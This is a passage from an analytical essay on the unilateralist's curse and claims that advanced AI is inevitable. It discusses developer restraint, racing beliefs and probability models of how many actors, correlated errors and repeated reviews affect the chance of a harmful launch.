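But outsiders may not know enough to judge. In the HIV example, telling the public exactly what the scientists found would mean publishing it. In their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the scientists could imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew the findings. This is hard to do fairly, since the scientists would be guessing the views of people who might disagree with them.

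There is also a case for excluding some capable actors from the vote. Suppose four nations agree to accept the result of a vote on geoengineering, while a fifth wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. The fifth would influence what the others do without giving up any freedom. Excluding that nation seems fair and might encourage nations to commit to accepting the result, but it wouldn't stop the fifth from going ahead.

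### When somebody ignores the rule

The principle of conformity fully cancels the curse only if everyone follows it, and those who are surest that the project is safe are likely to be the least willing to follow it. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, describes this problem for AI in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He argues that an actor who doesn't believe in the risks may rush ahead whatever the others do, and may not even want an agreement under which everyone slows down.

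Restraint by the others can still help. If three of the four actors in the earlier example use a threshold of 1 and the fourth acts on any positive estimate, the chance of a harmful launch is 21.5%. That is much higher than the 8.8% if all four use the threshold, but less than half the 49.9% if all four act on any positive estimate. This assumes that the fourth actor is no more optimistic than the rest. If it is certain to go ahead, the others can't change the outcome within the model.

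Carlsmith gives several reasons why a developer might drop out even then. It might find it unacceptable to be the one that destroys humanity, even if someone else is going to do so anyway. In that case it rejects the idea that a harmful act is permissible because someone else would otherwise do it. It might hope to take a little pressure off the others, and it could put more of its resources into safety research that everyone can use. It might also want to follow the policy it wishes every developer in its position would follow, which comes close to the principle of conformity.

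Restraint is easier for a developer with a lead, which can slow down and spend the time on safety without falling behind. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead." But the developer gains only as much time as its lead allows, which may be short if everyone is racing. If it drops out altogether, the remaining developers would still create the danger. Carlsmith therefore thinks restraint by individual developers can easily be inadequate, and focuses on how several could slow down together.

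### Useful mavericks

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the objection that much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who defied nearly everyone else. In the 2013 working paper, they concede that the principle of conformity could seem to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, an implication they call "embarrassing". The published version omits Galileo but keeps the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents showing how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of the people with access to the documents presumably thought a leak would do more harm than good, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had imagined a vote among them and followed the result.

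Bostrom and colleagues reply that a wider electorate, including the American public, might have voted for the leak. That may be true, but their reply makes the principle less useful as a guide. Someone who can choose which voters to imagine can usually find a group that agrees with them, so the electorate has to be chosen before anyone knows how it would vote.

They also suggest that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who did harm. Even if acting alone has done more good than harm overall, the curse could still be real, because in the past it may have partly made up for a fear of authority that held people back too much. If that is still so, removing the curse alone could make things worse. The working paper compares this to putting a new boot on one foot and leaving an old moccasin on the other.

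The working paper also considers whether past success was luck. A gambler can win a foolish bet, but nobody should expect to keep winning foolish bets for centuries. However, the bets people have made on science and invention may amount to a single large bet that new knowledge is good for humanity, which they have won so far. In that case, past success is no argument against being more careful now.

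Hornbein's 2020 post *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good* takes the historical record more seriously than Bostrom and colleagues do. He argues that many things still hold people back, including the urge to conform, loyalty to friends, punishment for dissent and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things. An undiscriminating principle of conformity, he writes, would add "just one more source of drag on progress". *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017), a blog post, similarly suggests that people may already conform by instinct about as much as the curse requires.

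Hornbein's examples include Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. The curse assumes a shared goal, but the authorities they defied had very different aims, so these cases are poor evidence about it. Another example, Ignaz Semmelweis, urged doctors to wash their hands, which they could try and then abandon if it failed. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm, is remembered for not starting anything. None of the four went ahead with an irreversible project that could have harmed everyone.

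Hornbein accepts that some areas, such as sharing weapons technology, call for particular caution. He thinks the curse adds little there because people widely understand the dangers and well-meaning individuals play at most a minor part. Neither is clearly true of advanced AI, since experts disagree about how dangerous it is and several leading developers say they are building it for everyone's benefit.

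One commenter on the post proposed "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally" as a compromise. People should form their own opinions and argue for them, since a group learns little from members who copy one another, but they should draw on many opinions before taking an important step. Under that rule, Galileo could have published and defended his theory. A developer could argue publicly that superintelligence is safe, but would need more than its own opinion to justify building it.

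### Institutions that already restrain people

Armstrong's more practical objection is that society doesn't depend on everyone reasoning well, because institutions such as courts and markets often turn people's errors to good use. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on to the next stage of development, even though rivals may have seen the same drug and rejected it. Later stages exist largely to find such dangers, so the researcher doesn't have to be right about the drug. Similarly, entrepreneurs often pursue ideas that most people consider worthless, and it is good that they try, even though most of them are probably mistaken.

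In both examples, one person's decision to go ahead doesn't settle the outcome, because regulators can reject the drug and customers can ignore the product. Armstrong's argument therefore works where something can still stop a bad project after it has started.

He lists three kinds of situation where that protection is weak. One is tail risk, a small chance of an extreme disaster. Such disasters are so rare that institutions get little practice at preventing them. His example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. When critics questioned its safety, the researchers turned to internal reviews and to colleagues with similar priorities, which work well enough for ordinary research. Experts also have little evidence about such risks, so they rely on theoretical models and reach very different conclusions, which he says makes the curse worse.

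Under the formula, doubling the typical error from 1 to 2 raises the chance that at least one of five actors starts a project with V* = −1 from 57.8% to 84.2%. Large errors are likely with AI because even its present abilities are hard to assess. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes current assessments of those abilities as imprecise and often wrong.

Armstrong's other two situations are poor regulation and new technology. In the 1920s, governments had no effective way to control pollution, so nothing stopped leaded petrol from going on sale and doing enormous harm. New technologies are often unregulated. That matters less when a government can quickly fix any problem, but a large technology company can release a new product to a huge number of people at once. If it becomes popular, governments may have great difficulty withdrawing it.

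Armstrong placed future AI in all three categories, but he concluded only that companies shouldn't rely on their own first judgment of the drawbacks and benefits of such technologies, not that they should never go ahead with them.

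## The case that belief in inevitability drives the race

The arguments for building AI and for restraint both start from how many actors could build it. On a third view, advanced AI looks inevitable because enough powerful people believe it is and act on that belief, and the number of actors who could build it matters little by itself.

Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted nuclear weapons, Borretti recalls in *On Inevitability*, but none of them built any. Borretti thinks that people who predicted at the time that such weapons would inevitably spread had a better case than people who call AI inevitable now.

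### A history of confident forecasts

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disagreements over whether AI will transform society come down to views of history more than to technical knowledge. They call people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to transform society "transformationalists", and people who doubt it "skeptics". Strong transformationalists are certain of it, while weak ones think it likely. Their history of the debate goes back more than a century:

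- *Henry Adams*, an American historian, noticed in 1904 how regularly coal extraction doubled, and proposed a general law of acceleration. He later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.
- *Vernor Vinge*, a computer scientist and novelist, wrote in 1983 that machines would inevitably bring about a "singularity", a point at which change becomes too fast to foresee. In 1993 he added competition to his reasons. People had so much to gain from superintelligence that they would stop at nothing to get it first.
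- *Ray Kurzweil*, an inventor, accepts that progress in any one technology eventually levels off. But he argues that a new technology then takes over and improves even faster, so that progress as a whole keeps accelerating. He expects the singularity in the mid-2040s.

Skeptics have made bad forecasts too. Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's most persistent critic, predicted in 2005 that internet use would level off at about 72%. In the United States it has since reached about 92%.

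Fisher and Severini say that any forecaster has to answer three questions, at least implicitly: whether people can create non-biological intelligence and would recognise it, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stall. In their account, progress accelerates when innovations appear faster than new bottlenecks and stagnates when they appear more slowly.

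They don't think science can settle any of these questions, so someone who calls AGI inevitable has to be certain of several debatable claims at once. Even a forecaster who was 80% sure of each of three independent assumptions would be only 51% sure of all three. But the case for acceleration has become stronger since they wrote. *Pacing the Frontier*, the 2026 statement by AI company employees, reports that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research.

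Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors "have come to believe it is so". They base this conclusion on Vinge's point about competition and don't test it. Their historical examples are all forecasts, and they give no indication that Adams's forecast led anyone to mine coal faster.

### Two essays by chief executives

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, looks at how the heads of two leading AI companies present the future. The study is a close reading of Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, about a thousand words long, and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, about ten times that length. Both men published their essays in the autumn of 2024. Barkett finds four rhetorical moves in both:

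- *Exempting oneself from criticism.* Amodei says he dislikes it when AI leaders talk like prophets. He then predicts cures for most cancers and a doubling of the human lifespan.
- *Making choices look like history.* Altman presents the "Intelligence Age" as the successor to the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages. He reduces decades of disputed research and investment to "deep learning worked".
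- *Admitting risks without changing the conclusion.* Altman writes that AI "will not be an entirely positive story", and in the same sentence that the upside is tremendous.
- *Appearing indispensable.* Neither man discusses competitors or revenue. Each describes a future that readers could hardly imagine reaching without companies like his.

Some of the evidence for the second move is weaker than Barkett suggests. Altman writes that "compute, energy, and human will" pave the path to the Intelligence Age, so reaching it depends partly on what people choose. When Amodei describes where humanity "was already headed," he is writing about democracy and the rule of law, which he hopes AI will bring sooner. He did say that powerful AI was probably inevitable, but in a separate essay from January 2026.

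A close reading can show how a writer makes a future seem settled, but not whether readers believed it or whether any company built faster as a result. Barkett says the study has no evidence about readers. It also covers only two texts, from companies in similar positions.

Barkett considers a more ordinary explanation: talk of inevitability keeps a company's valuation high, and talk of helping humanity keeps regulators friendly. Barkett accepts this as part of the explanation but thinks such essays also help create the authority the companies claim. This matters here because an executive could call AI inevitable to reassure investors without believing it.

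### How the expectation confirms itself

Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, lists competition, money and military advantage as causes of the race, and adds a cultural story in which progress is inevitable and good. Everyone might privately agree that racing ahead is madness, he writes, but nobody wants to urge caution while others surge ahead. Step by step, the process works like this:

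1. Each developer expects the others to keep building.
2. Each thinks it would be worse to stay out while the others build than to join them. It might lose money or influence, or the chance to build AI more safely.
3. So each of them builds.
4. Each sees the others building and concludes that it was right to expect this.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) discusses Stargate, a $500 billion AI infrastructure project that its backers justify by the need to stay competitive. Rivals can then point to Stargate to justify projects of their own.

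Developers' expectations of each other can determine whether they build, even when the technology and the danger stay the same. Suppose five developers would all prefer to hold back together, but each will do so only if it sees at least an 80% chance that all four others will too. If each thinks that any given rival is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the rest, the chance that all four do is 0.9 to the fourth power, or 65.6%, so all five build. If each thinks that any given rival is 95% likely to hold back, the chance is 81.5%, and all five hold back.

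In the first case, each developer thought its rivals would very probably hold back, then saw them all build, so it will trust them less next time.

The number of developers still matters in this example because it determines how much trust each one needs. With two developers, each has to be 80% confident in the other. With five, each has to be 94.6% confident in each rival, and with twenty, 98.8%.

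This process differs from the unilateralist's curse because nobody has to be too optimistic about the project. All five developers could correctly judge it harmful and build it anyway. Pooling estimates of the project's value almost eliminates the curse, but these developers would learn nothing new from doing so. They need to know what the others will do. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, writing that it "helps establish common knowledge" that developers may need ways to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

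Governments could change what developers expect of one another, but lawmakers may also believe the race is inevitable, as Senator Blumenthal did when he predicted that a pause wouldn't happen. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the idea that another company will always build AGI gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands".

Sharpe tries to weaken the expectation with examples of restraint. Governments agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967 and biological weapons in 1972, and many countries have banned human cloning. He concedes that the test ban only moved testing underground, that nobody stood to make much money from biological weapons, and that compliance would be much harder to check for AI. His examples show that rivals can sometimes agree to hold back, but not that they are likely to do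 so with AI.

### Racing without being in a race

People can also race when they have nothing to gain from it. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines chess champions playing aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their strategy is a mistake because they aren't in a chess tournament. Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks AI developers may be making a similar mistake. She compares them to cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

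She makes the distinction because developers use the race to justify imposing risks on everyone else and giving up on agreements with rivals who would supposedly lose too much by stopping. Even if every developer is going fast, both justifications fail unless going fast is actually in each developer's interest.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as developing AI mainly to reach AGI before others do. They point out that if China has no plans to build AGI quickly, the United States has no urgent need to race.

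The available evidence suggests that China's government has had other priorities. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on spreading AI through industry and doesn't mention AGI. The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 mentions AGI only cautiously. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state programme to build AGI would probably require. Public documents can't rule out secret plans, though, and the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they are pursuing AGI.

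According to Transformer, Altman warned US intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

A false belief that China is racing to build advanced AI could become true. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Matthew Rendall and his co-authors warn that China may feel compelled to race if this belief takes hold. Transformer reports an early sign of how that might happen. The first line of the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan says the country is in a race for global dominance. At a meeting in Shanghai that summer, a Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

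But beliefs about China can explain only part of the race, because American companies have each other to worry about whatever China does. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the argument that the race to AGI is mainly between these companies.

### If the belief is true

A belief can be self-fulfilling and still be true. In a bank run, depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to, and the bank fails as a result. A depositor who understands this but leaves their savings in the bank loses them anyway. Likewise, if one of the five developers stops believing that AI is inevitable, the other four will still build it.

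Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, made a stronger objection in the comments on Sharpe's essay. He argued that if the United States slowed down without an agreement, its lead over China would shrink, leaving it less room to slow down later, when AI was more dangerous and extra time for safety work mattered more. He compared this to NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons while Russia and China kept theirs.

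Another commenter, Larks, suggested three ways a pause by one country might help. The other country might gain a large enough lead that it could take more care. It might feel less hurried and pause too. Or it might slow down because it had been copying the leader. Shulman thought the first two possible but unlikely. He saw some truth in the third, but still expected the gap to narrow.

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, replied to Sharpe that people who call a pause unrealistic help make it so. Shulman answered that campaigners should also consider what happens if they fail, and that winning a pause only in the United States might make things worse. He supported an international agreement instead.

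Shulman's objection is a good reason for one country not to stop alone. It gives much less support to the inevitability claim, which is about what any feasible group could do together. In the example, all five developers hold back if their confidence in one another rises by a few percentage points, so the belief that AI is inevitable is true only as long as they share it.

### Telling belief from incentive

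One way to find out what drives developers is to ask whether speed benefits them. In a 2023 essay for Time, Grace wrote that this depends on several factors, including how much safety a slower pace would add, how much one developer's precautions protect everyone, and whether coming second would be a small loss or a disaster. If coming second would be a small loss and slowing down would make AI much safer, developers who race are mistaken about their own interests.

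Another way to test whether belief in inevitability drives the race is to see what developers do when they expect their rivals to stop. If they would build anyway, changing their expectations won't stop them. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every other major AI company were willing to join. He answered "I think so," according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

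Matthew Barnett of Mechanize gave a different explanation in reply to Sharpe. He argued that the laboratories only appear to be racing. Since a catastrophe would kill their own staff too, each picks the pace it thinks best, and they disagree about the benefits and risks. If so, a promise by rivals to stop shouldn't change anyone's mind. Hassabis suggested that it would change his, which is some evidence against Barnett's explanation, although the pause was hypothetical and he risked nothing by saying so.

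Later that year, expectations seemed to shift. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that on 12 September the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. One would expect such a sudden change if each had been waiting for the others. But Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, connected the alarm to a series of incidents and new warnings from researchers. The companies may have changed their minds about the danger, about their rivals or about both. Martin thought competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely.

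Anthropic then made a larger sacrifice, announcing on 30 November that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. 凤凰网's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reported that within hours OpenAI proposed two safety principles for the whole industry. But OpenAI may already have been moving in that direction, since it had published a new safety framework on 18 November, and proposing principles is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model. If a rival delayed its own training once it could verify that Anthropic had done so, that would be better evidence that belief in inevitability drives the race.

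## Do many actors make the outcome certain?

Even if many actors can build advanced AI, it isn't certain that one of them will, so what they expect of one another may still matter. In the formula for the curse, the chance that at least one of N actors starts a harmful project is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that any one of them misjudges it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the result climbs towards 1 as N grows. But with a finite number of actors and p below 1, it never reaches 1, and how close it comes depends on p as well as N.

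### How many actors, and how harmful a project

The table varies the number of actors and the true value of the project. As before, the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Actors | V* = −1 | V* = −2 | V* = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.2% | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 10.9% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 36.9% | 2.7% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 90.0% | 12.6% |
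| Actors needed for a 99% chance | 27 | 201 | 3,410 |

The strength of the case for inevitability depends on V*. Twenty actors are almost certain to start the project in the first column, but they would start one with V* = −2 only a little over a third of the time, and one with V* = −3 hardly ever. At V* = −4, it would take about 145,000 actors to make a launch 99% likely.

The model measures harm relative to the size of a typical error, so V* = −3 means that the harm is three times as large as the mistakes people usually make in estimating it. V* therefore indicates how obvious the harm is, rather than how severe. A project that would kill everyone could still have V* = −1 if well-informed people could easily be wrong by that much, and the disagreement among experts suggests that something like this may be true of advanced AI.

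Better evidence can offset a large number of actors. Halving everyone's typical error has the same effect as doubling the harm, so with twenty actors and V* = −1, it would cut the chance of a launch from 96.8% to 36.9%.

Under the formula, a few actors are enough to make it almost certain that someone will start a project that isn't harmful. If V* were exactly 0, so that the project did neither good nor harm, at least one of five actors would start it 96.9% of the time. Anyone who thinks advanced AI would be good for the world can therefore conclude that someone will build it, even if only a handful of actors are capable of doing so. The formula gives much weaker support to the view that AI is both inevitable and plainly harmful.

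### How wrong anyone can be

If actors' errors follow a bell curve, they have no upper limit, so however harmful the project, there is a tiny chance that any given actor overrates it by enough to go ahead. With enough actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead becomes large. It approaches certainty entirely because errors have no upper limit. If no error could exceed the harm, p, the chance that a given actor goes ahead, would be zero, and so would the chance of a launch for any number of actors.

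Suppose, for example, that errors are spread evenly between −1.73 and +1.73, which gives them the same standard deviation as before. Nobody can then mistake a project with V* = −2 for a good one, so no number of actors would ever start it. With bell-curve errors, at least one of twenty actors starts it 36.9% of the time. But at V* = −1, the evenly spread errors raise the chance that at least one of five actors starts the project from 57.8% to 69.5%, because moderately large mistakes become more common even though the largest ones disappear.

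Very large errors could also be more common than the bell curve predicts. If errors follow a Laplace distribution instead, the chance that at least one of twenty actors starts a project with V* = −3 rises from 2.7% to 13.4%. All three distributions have the same standard deviation, so knowing the typical size of people's errors is not enough to choose between them. The chance that someone starts the project depends on how often people are extremely wrong, and such cases are too rare to give much data.

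Among eight billion people, someone will hold almost any belief about AI, but a person with a wild belief can't build a frontier system alone. They would have to persuade investors, engineers and chip suppliers, some of whom would probably notice a very large mistake. Serious errors are still possible, since all of these people can be wrong together, but the need to persuade them makes it doubtful that errors in such organisations have the unlimited range the argument depends on.

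### Errors that actors share

The formula also assumes that each actor errs independently. To relax this, divide each actor's error into a part that everyone shares and a part of its own:

error of actor i = √ρ · S + √(1 − ρ) · Eᵢ

Here S is the same for everyone, Eᵢ is private to actor i, and ρ is the correlation between any two actors' errors. Both parts follow the same bell curve as before, and the square roots keep the total error the same size. Once S is fixed, only the private parts differ, and those are independent. So the chance that all N actors hold back can be worked out for each value of S as before and then averaged over all the values S might take:

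P = 1 − ∫ φ(s) · F((−V* − √ρ · s) / √(1 − ρ))^N ds

where φ(s) is the height of the bell curve at s. For V* = −1, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | 5 actors | 20 actors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8% | 96.8% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 65.4% |
| 0.77 | 31.7% | 45.4% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |

If the actors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, it takes more than 9,000 actors to make a launch 99% likely, compared with 27 if the errors are independent. The chance still approaches 1 as the number of actors grows, because part of each actor's error is independent of the others'. The number of actors stops mattering only when their errors are identical.

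Nobody has measured this correlation for AI developers. Developers read much of the same research and recruit from the same small group of specialists, so the correlation is unlikely to be zero. It could rise if they came to rely on AI systems to judge whether a project was safe. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Although different companies built the models, their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, the figure used in the table. For human forecasters, Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3.

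Some of that correlation would appear among any forecasters, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone who called it unlikely is wrong in the same direction. The human range comes from earlier research on other questions, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Spiro found no clear sign that the models' biases had spread to Metaculus forecasters after the launch of ChatGPT, although the test was too weak to detect a small effect.

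Shared errors make a harmful launch less likely, but they also weaken the best remedy. In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List (2002) imagine that the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. If every juror relies on that hair, adding jurors doesn't help. Dietrich and List prove that as such a jury grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading, which is usually less than 1.

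Correlated errors also limit the effect of adding actors when they decide by majority vote. If their errors are independent, a very large number of voters would almost never approve a project with V* = −1, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, adding voters can't bring the chance of approval below 7.9%.

### Asking the same question again

The calculations so far assume that each actor decides only once. In practice, an actor that holds back can reconsider later, whereas a decision to build may be final. If five actors each review the project four times, with an independent error each time, the probability of a launch at V* = −1 rises from 57.8% to 96.8%, the same as for twenty actors deciding once. This is probably the best mathematical argument for inevitability, because it applies even if few actors are capable of building advanced AI.

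This depends on the errors being new each time, though, and people who review their own decisions tend to repeat their earlier judgments. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, briefly showed people between 50 and 100 asterisks and asked them to estimate the number. Averaging one person's repeated estimates improved accuracy, so the errors differed enough to partly cancel out. After twelve practice rounds with feedback, people became much more accurate, but they also gave almost the same answer every time, so averaging one person's answers no longer helped, although averaging different people's answers still did.

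A person's second guess is somewhat more independent of the first if time has passed. In an experiment by the psychologists Vul and Pashler, people guessed the answers to general knowledge questions twice, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States. Averaging the two guesses helped more when they were three weeks apart than when the second immediately followed the first. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment and found that averaging helped both immediately and after three weeks. Using a different method may also help, but *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, a study of how people estimate correlations, found that adding experts generally improved accuracy much more than having the same expert use more methods.

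Counting asterisks is very different from judging superintelligence, but these experiments suggest that four reviews by one company count as fewer than four reviews by different companies. Even so, repetitive reviews add to the danger. If the errors in a company's own reviews have a correlation of 0.9, five companies with four reviews each start the harmful project 75% of the time, compared with 57.8% if each company reviews it once and 96.8% if all the errors are independent.

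Reviewers may also learn something between reviews. If new evidence halved their typical error, the chance of a harmful launch would be 10.9% in a new review by all five actors, down from 57.8% in the first. The project may also change. If safety research made a harmful system beneficial, a later decision to build it would no longer be a mistake, and it wouldn't prove that the harmful version was inevitable.

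### Whether it happens and when

If the same actors review a project forever and the chance of a launch never falls, somebody is certain to start it eventually. But the wait can be short or very long. Suppose each actor conducts one new, independent review a year. The table shows the average time until somebody starts the project, and how much longer it takes if one actor drops out permanently.

| Actors and true value | Average wait | Added delay if one drops out |
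|---|---|---|
| 20 actors, V* = −1 | 1.03 years | about 2 days |
| 5 actors, V* = −1 | 1.7 years | about 3 months |
| 2 actors, V* = −1 | 3.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 5 actors, V* = −3 | 149 years | 37 years |

Someone will eventually start the project in all four cases, so a developer cannot tell from that alone whether dropping out would delay it by two days or by a generation.

The hydrogen bomb shows how long it can take for someone to reveal a secret. The United States first tested one in 1952, and more than two decades passed before anyone published how it worked. According to Bostrom and colleagues, only four governments are thought to have known the mechanism by the late 1970s, and each had decided not to reveal it. Then the staff of The Progressive, an American magazine, pieced it together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. The case also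 shows how easily people miscount the actors, since the journalists worked out the mechanism without access to any government's secrets.

Even an endless series of reviews doesn't guarantee a launch if the chance of a mistake falls quickly enough. If five actors together have a 57.8% chance of a harmful launch in the first year, and that chance halves each year, there is a 22% chance that none of them ever launches the project. To show that a harmful project is inevitable, one has to show both that there will always be another opportunity to launch it and that the chance of a mistake won't fall too quickly.

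### What one actor's abstention changes

Developers who say "someone else will" are usually thinking of a project they are ready to start themselves. The model gives the probability that another actor will go ahead if they abstain. With independent errors and V* = −1, if one of five actors abstains, the probability that at least one of the other four goes ahead is 49.9%. With twenty actors, the probability that at least one of the other nineteen goes ahead is 96.2%.

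So among five actors, the prediction is right only about half the time. When one of the five drops out, the overall risk falls only from 57.8% to 49.9%, because most of the time that actor would have rejected the project anyway. But when the actor has misjudged the project and is about to start it, abstaining prevents the harm 50.1% of the time.

With twenty actors, the figure is 3.8%, or about 1 in 27. A developer could reasonably call that small, but if the project could kill everyone, a 1 in 27 chance of preventing that would be worth a great deal.

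The prediction that someone else will go ahead is also less likely to be true when the harm is clearer. At least one of the other nineteen actors goes ahead 35.4% of the time when V* = −2, but only 2.5% of the time when V* = −3. A developer about to start a project with V* = −3 would almost certainly be the only one.

If one actor in a group of five abstains from a good project, the other four would almost certainly start it anyway. Abstaining prevents half of the harmful launches that actor would have caused and loses almost none of the benefits, provided the others keep trusting their own estimates. But if all five abstained for this reason, nobody would start the good project.

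When actors' errors are correlated, an actor who wrongly judges a project to be good is more likely to be right that someone else will go ahead with it. If the correlation is 0.5 and one of five actors makes this mistake, at least one of the others makes it too 74% of the time. One actor's mistake is partly a sign that the evidence has misled everyone. A mistaken developer would therefore be right to expect others to go ahead, but their doing so would not be evidence that the project was safe.

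### Actors who reason about one another

All these figures are for actors that simply follow their own estimates. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, the LessWrong post that supplied the earlier example of five scientists, examines what would happen if actors reasoned carefully about one another. It adapts the jury model of Feddersen and Pesendorfer to look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no actor could do better by changing only its own strategy.

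Suppose fifteen actors all want the best for everyone but can't communicate. The project they are considering is as likely to be good as bad, going ahead with a bad project is as serious a mistake as forgoing a good one, and each actor's impression of the project is right 75% of the time.

As with the five scientists, the fifteen actors can't all simply act on a favourable impression. An actor's choice is decisive only if the other fourteen stay silent, and their silence would then leave odds of about 1.6 million to 1 that the project is bad. But if all fifteen always held back, the others' silence would give an actor no information. An actor with a favourable impression would then face odds of 3 to 1 that the project is good, so they should go ahead.

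*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* describes a solution between the two. Actors with unfavourable impressions always hold back, and those with favourable impressions have about a 15% chance of going ahead. Each actor is then silent 89.1% of the time if the project is good and 96.4% of the time if it is bad. One actor's silence is very weak evidence, shifting the odds towards "bad" by a factor of only about 1.08. But the silence of fourteen other actors shifts the odds by a factor of 3, which cancels the 3 to 1 odds in favour of "good" from an actor's own favourable impression. Going ahead and holding back are then equally good choices, so the actor has no reason to change the 15% probability.

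With this strategy, the fifteen actors start a harmful project 42.6% of the time and miss a good one 17.7% of the time. If they had all followed their own impressions, they would have started the harmful one 98.7% of the time.

Adding more actors hardly changes this, because each of them becomes more reluctant as the group grows. Write a for the accuracy of each impression. As the number of actors increases without limit, the chance of starting a harmful project approaches

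1 − ((1 − a)/a)^((1 − a)/(2a − 1))

For a = 0.75, the chance that someone carries out the harmful project approaches 1 − (1/3)^(1/2), or 42.3%, as the number of actors grows. The chance of missing a good project approaches (1/3)^(3/2), or 19.2%. So even an unlimited number of capable actors, each free to act alone, doesn't make the harmful project certain.

The group still makes more mistakes on average than one of its members would alone, since a single actor who followed their own impression would be wrong only 25% of the time in either direction. Because the actors can't agree on who should decide, they have to leave the decision partly to chance, which wastes much of what they know. A majority vote of the fifteen would be wrong only 1.7% of the time.

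The stakes make a large difference too. If starting a harmful project is twice as bad as missing a good one, the limit for harmful launches falls from 42.3% to 18.4%, though the actors then miss 54.4% of good projects. If it is more than three times as bad, nobody ever goes ahead, because a project that looks good to an actor still has a 25% chance of being harmful, which is too high a risk at those stakes. Seeing that others haven't gone ahead can only make the project look worse. Careful actors with evidence of this quality will therefore never start a sufficiently dangerous project, however many of them there are.

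### Evidence that comes in degrees

The 42.3% limit depends on every impression being either favourable or unfavourable, but real evidence varies in strength. In *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, Duggan and Martinelli (1998) let jurors receive evidence of any strength. These jurors generally don't need to randomise, because each can choose a cutoff and vote to convict only if the evidence is stronger.

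The initial conclusion was that juries that must be unanimous would keep making mistakes however large they grew. The 1999 version of *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries* narrowed this to cases that meet a certain condition, and showed that mistakes may disappear without it. According to a review of the published article, *A Bayesian model of voting in juries* (2002), the condition is that the likelihood ratio is bounded, meaning there is a limit to how strongly a single piece of evidence can favour one side.

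The result carries over because actors who can each go ahead alone must all choose to hold back to prevent the action, just as jurors must all vote guilty to convict. Impressions that are right 75% of the time have a bounded likelihood ratio, as each can shift the odds by at most a factor of 3. Bell-curve estimates have no such bound, so a high enough estimate can outweigh the evidence from any number of other actors holding back.

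Suppose the project is equally likely to have V* = +1 or V* = −1, both mistakes are equally bad, and the actors' errors are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. If every actor uses the best cutoff for the group's size, a group of five starts a harmful project 7.8% of the time, and a group of twenty does so 3.6% of the time. The larger group also misses a good project less often, 1.8% of the time compared with 5.3%.

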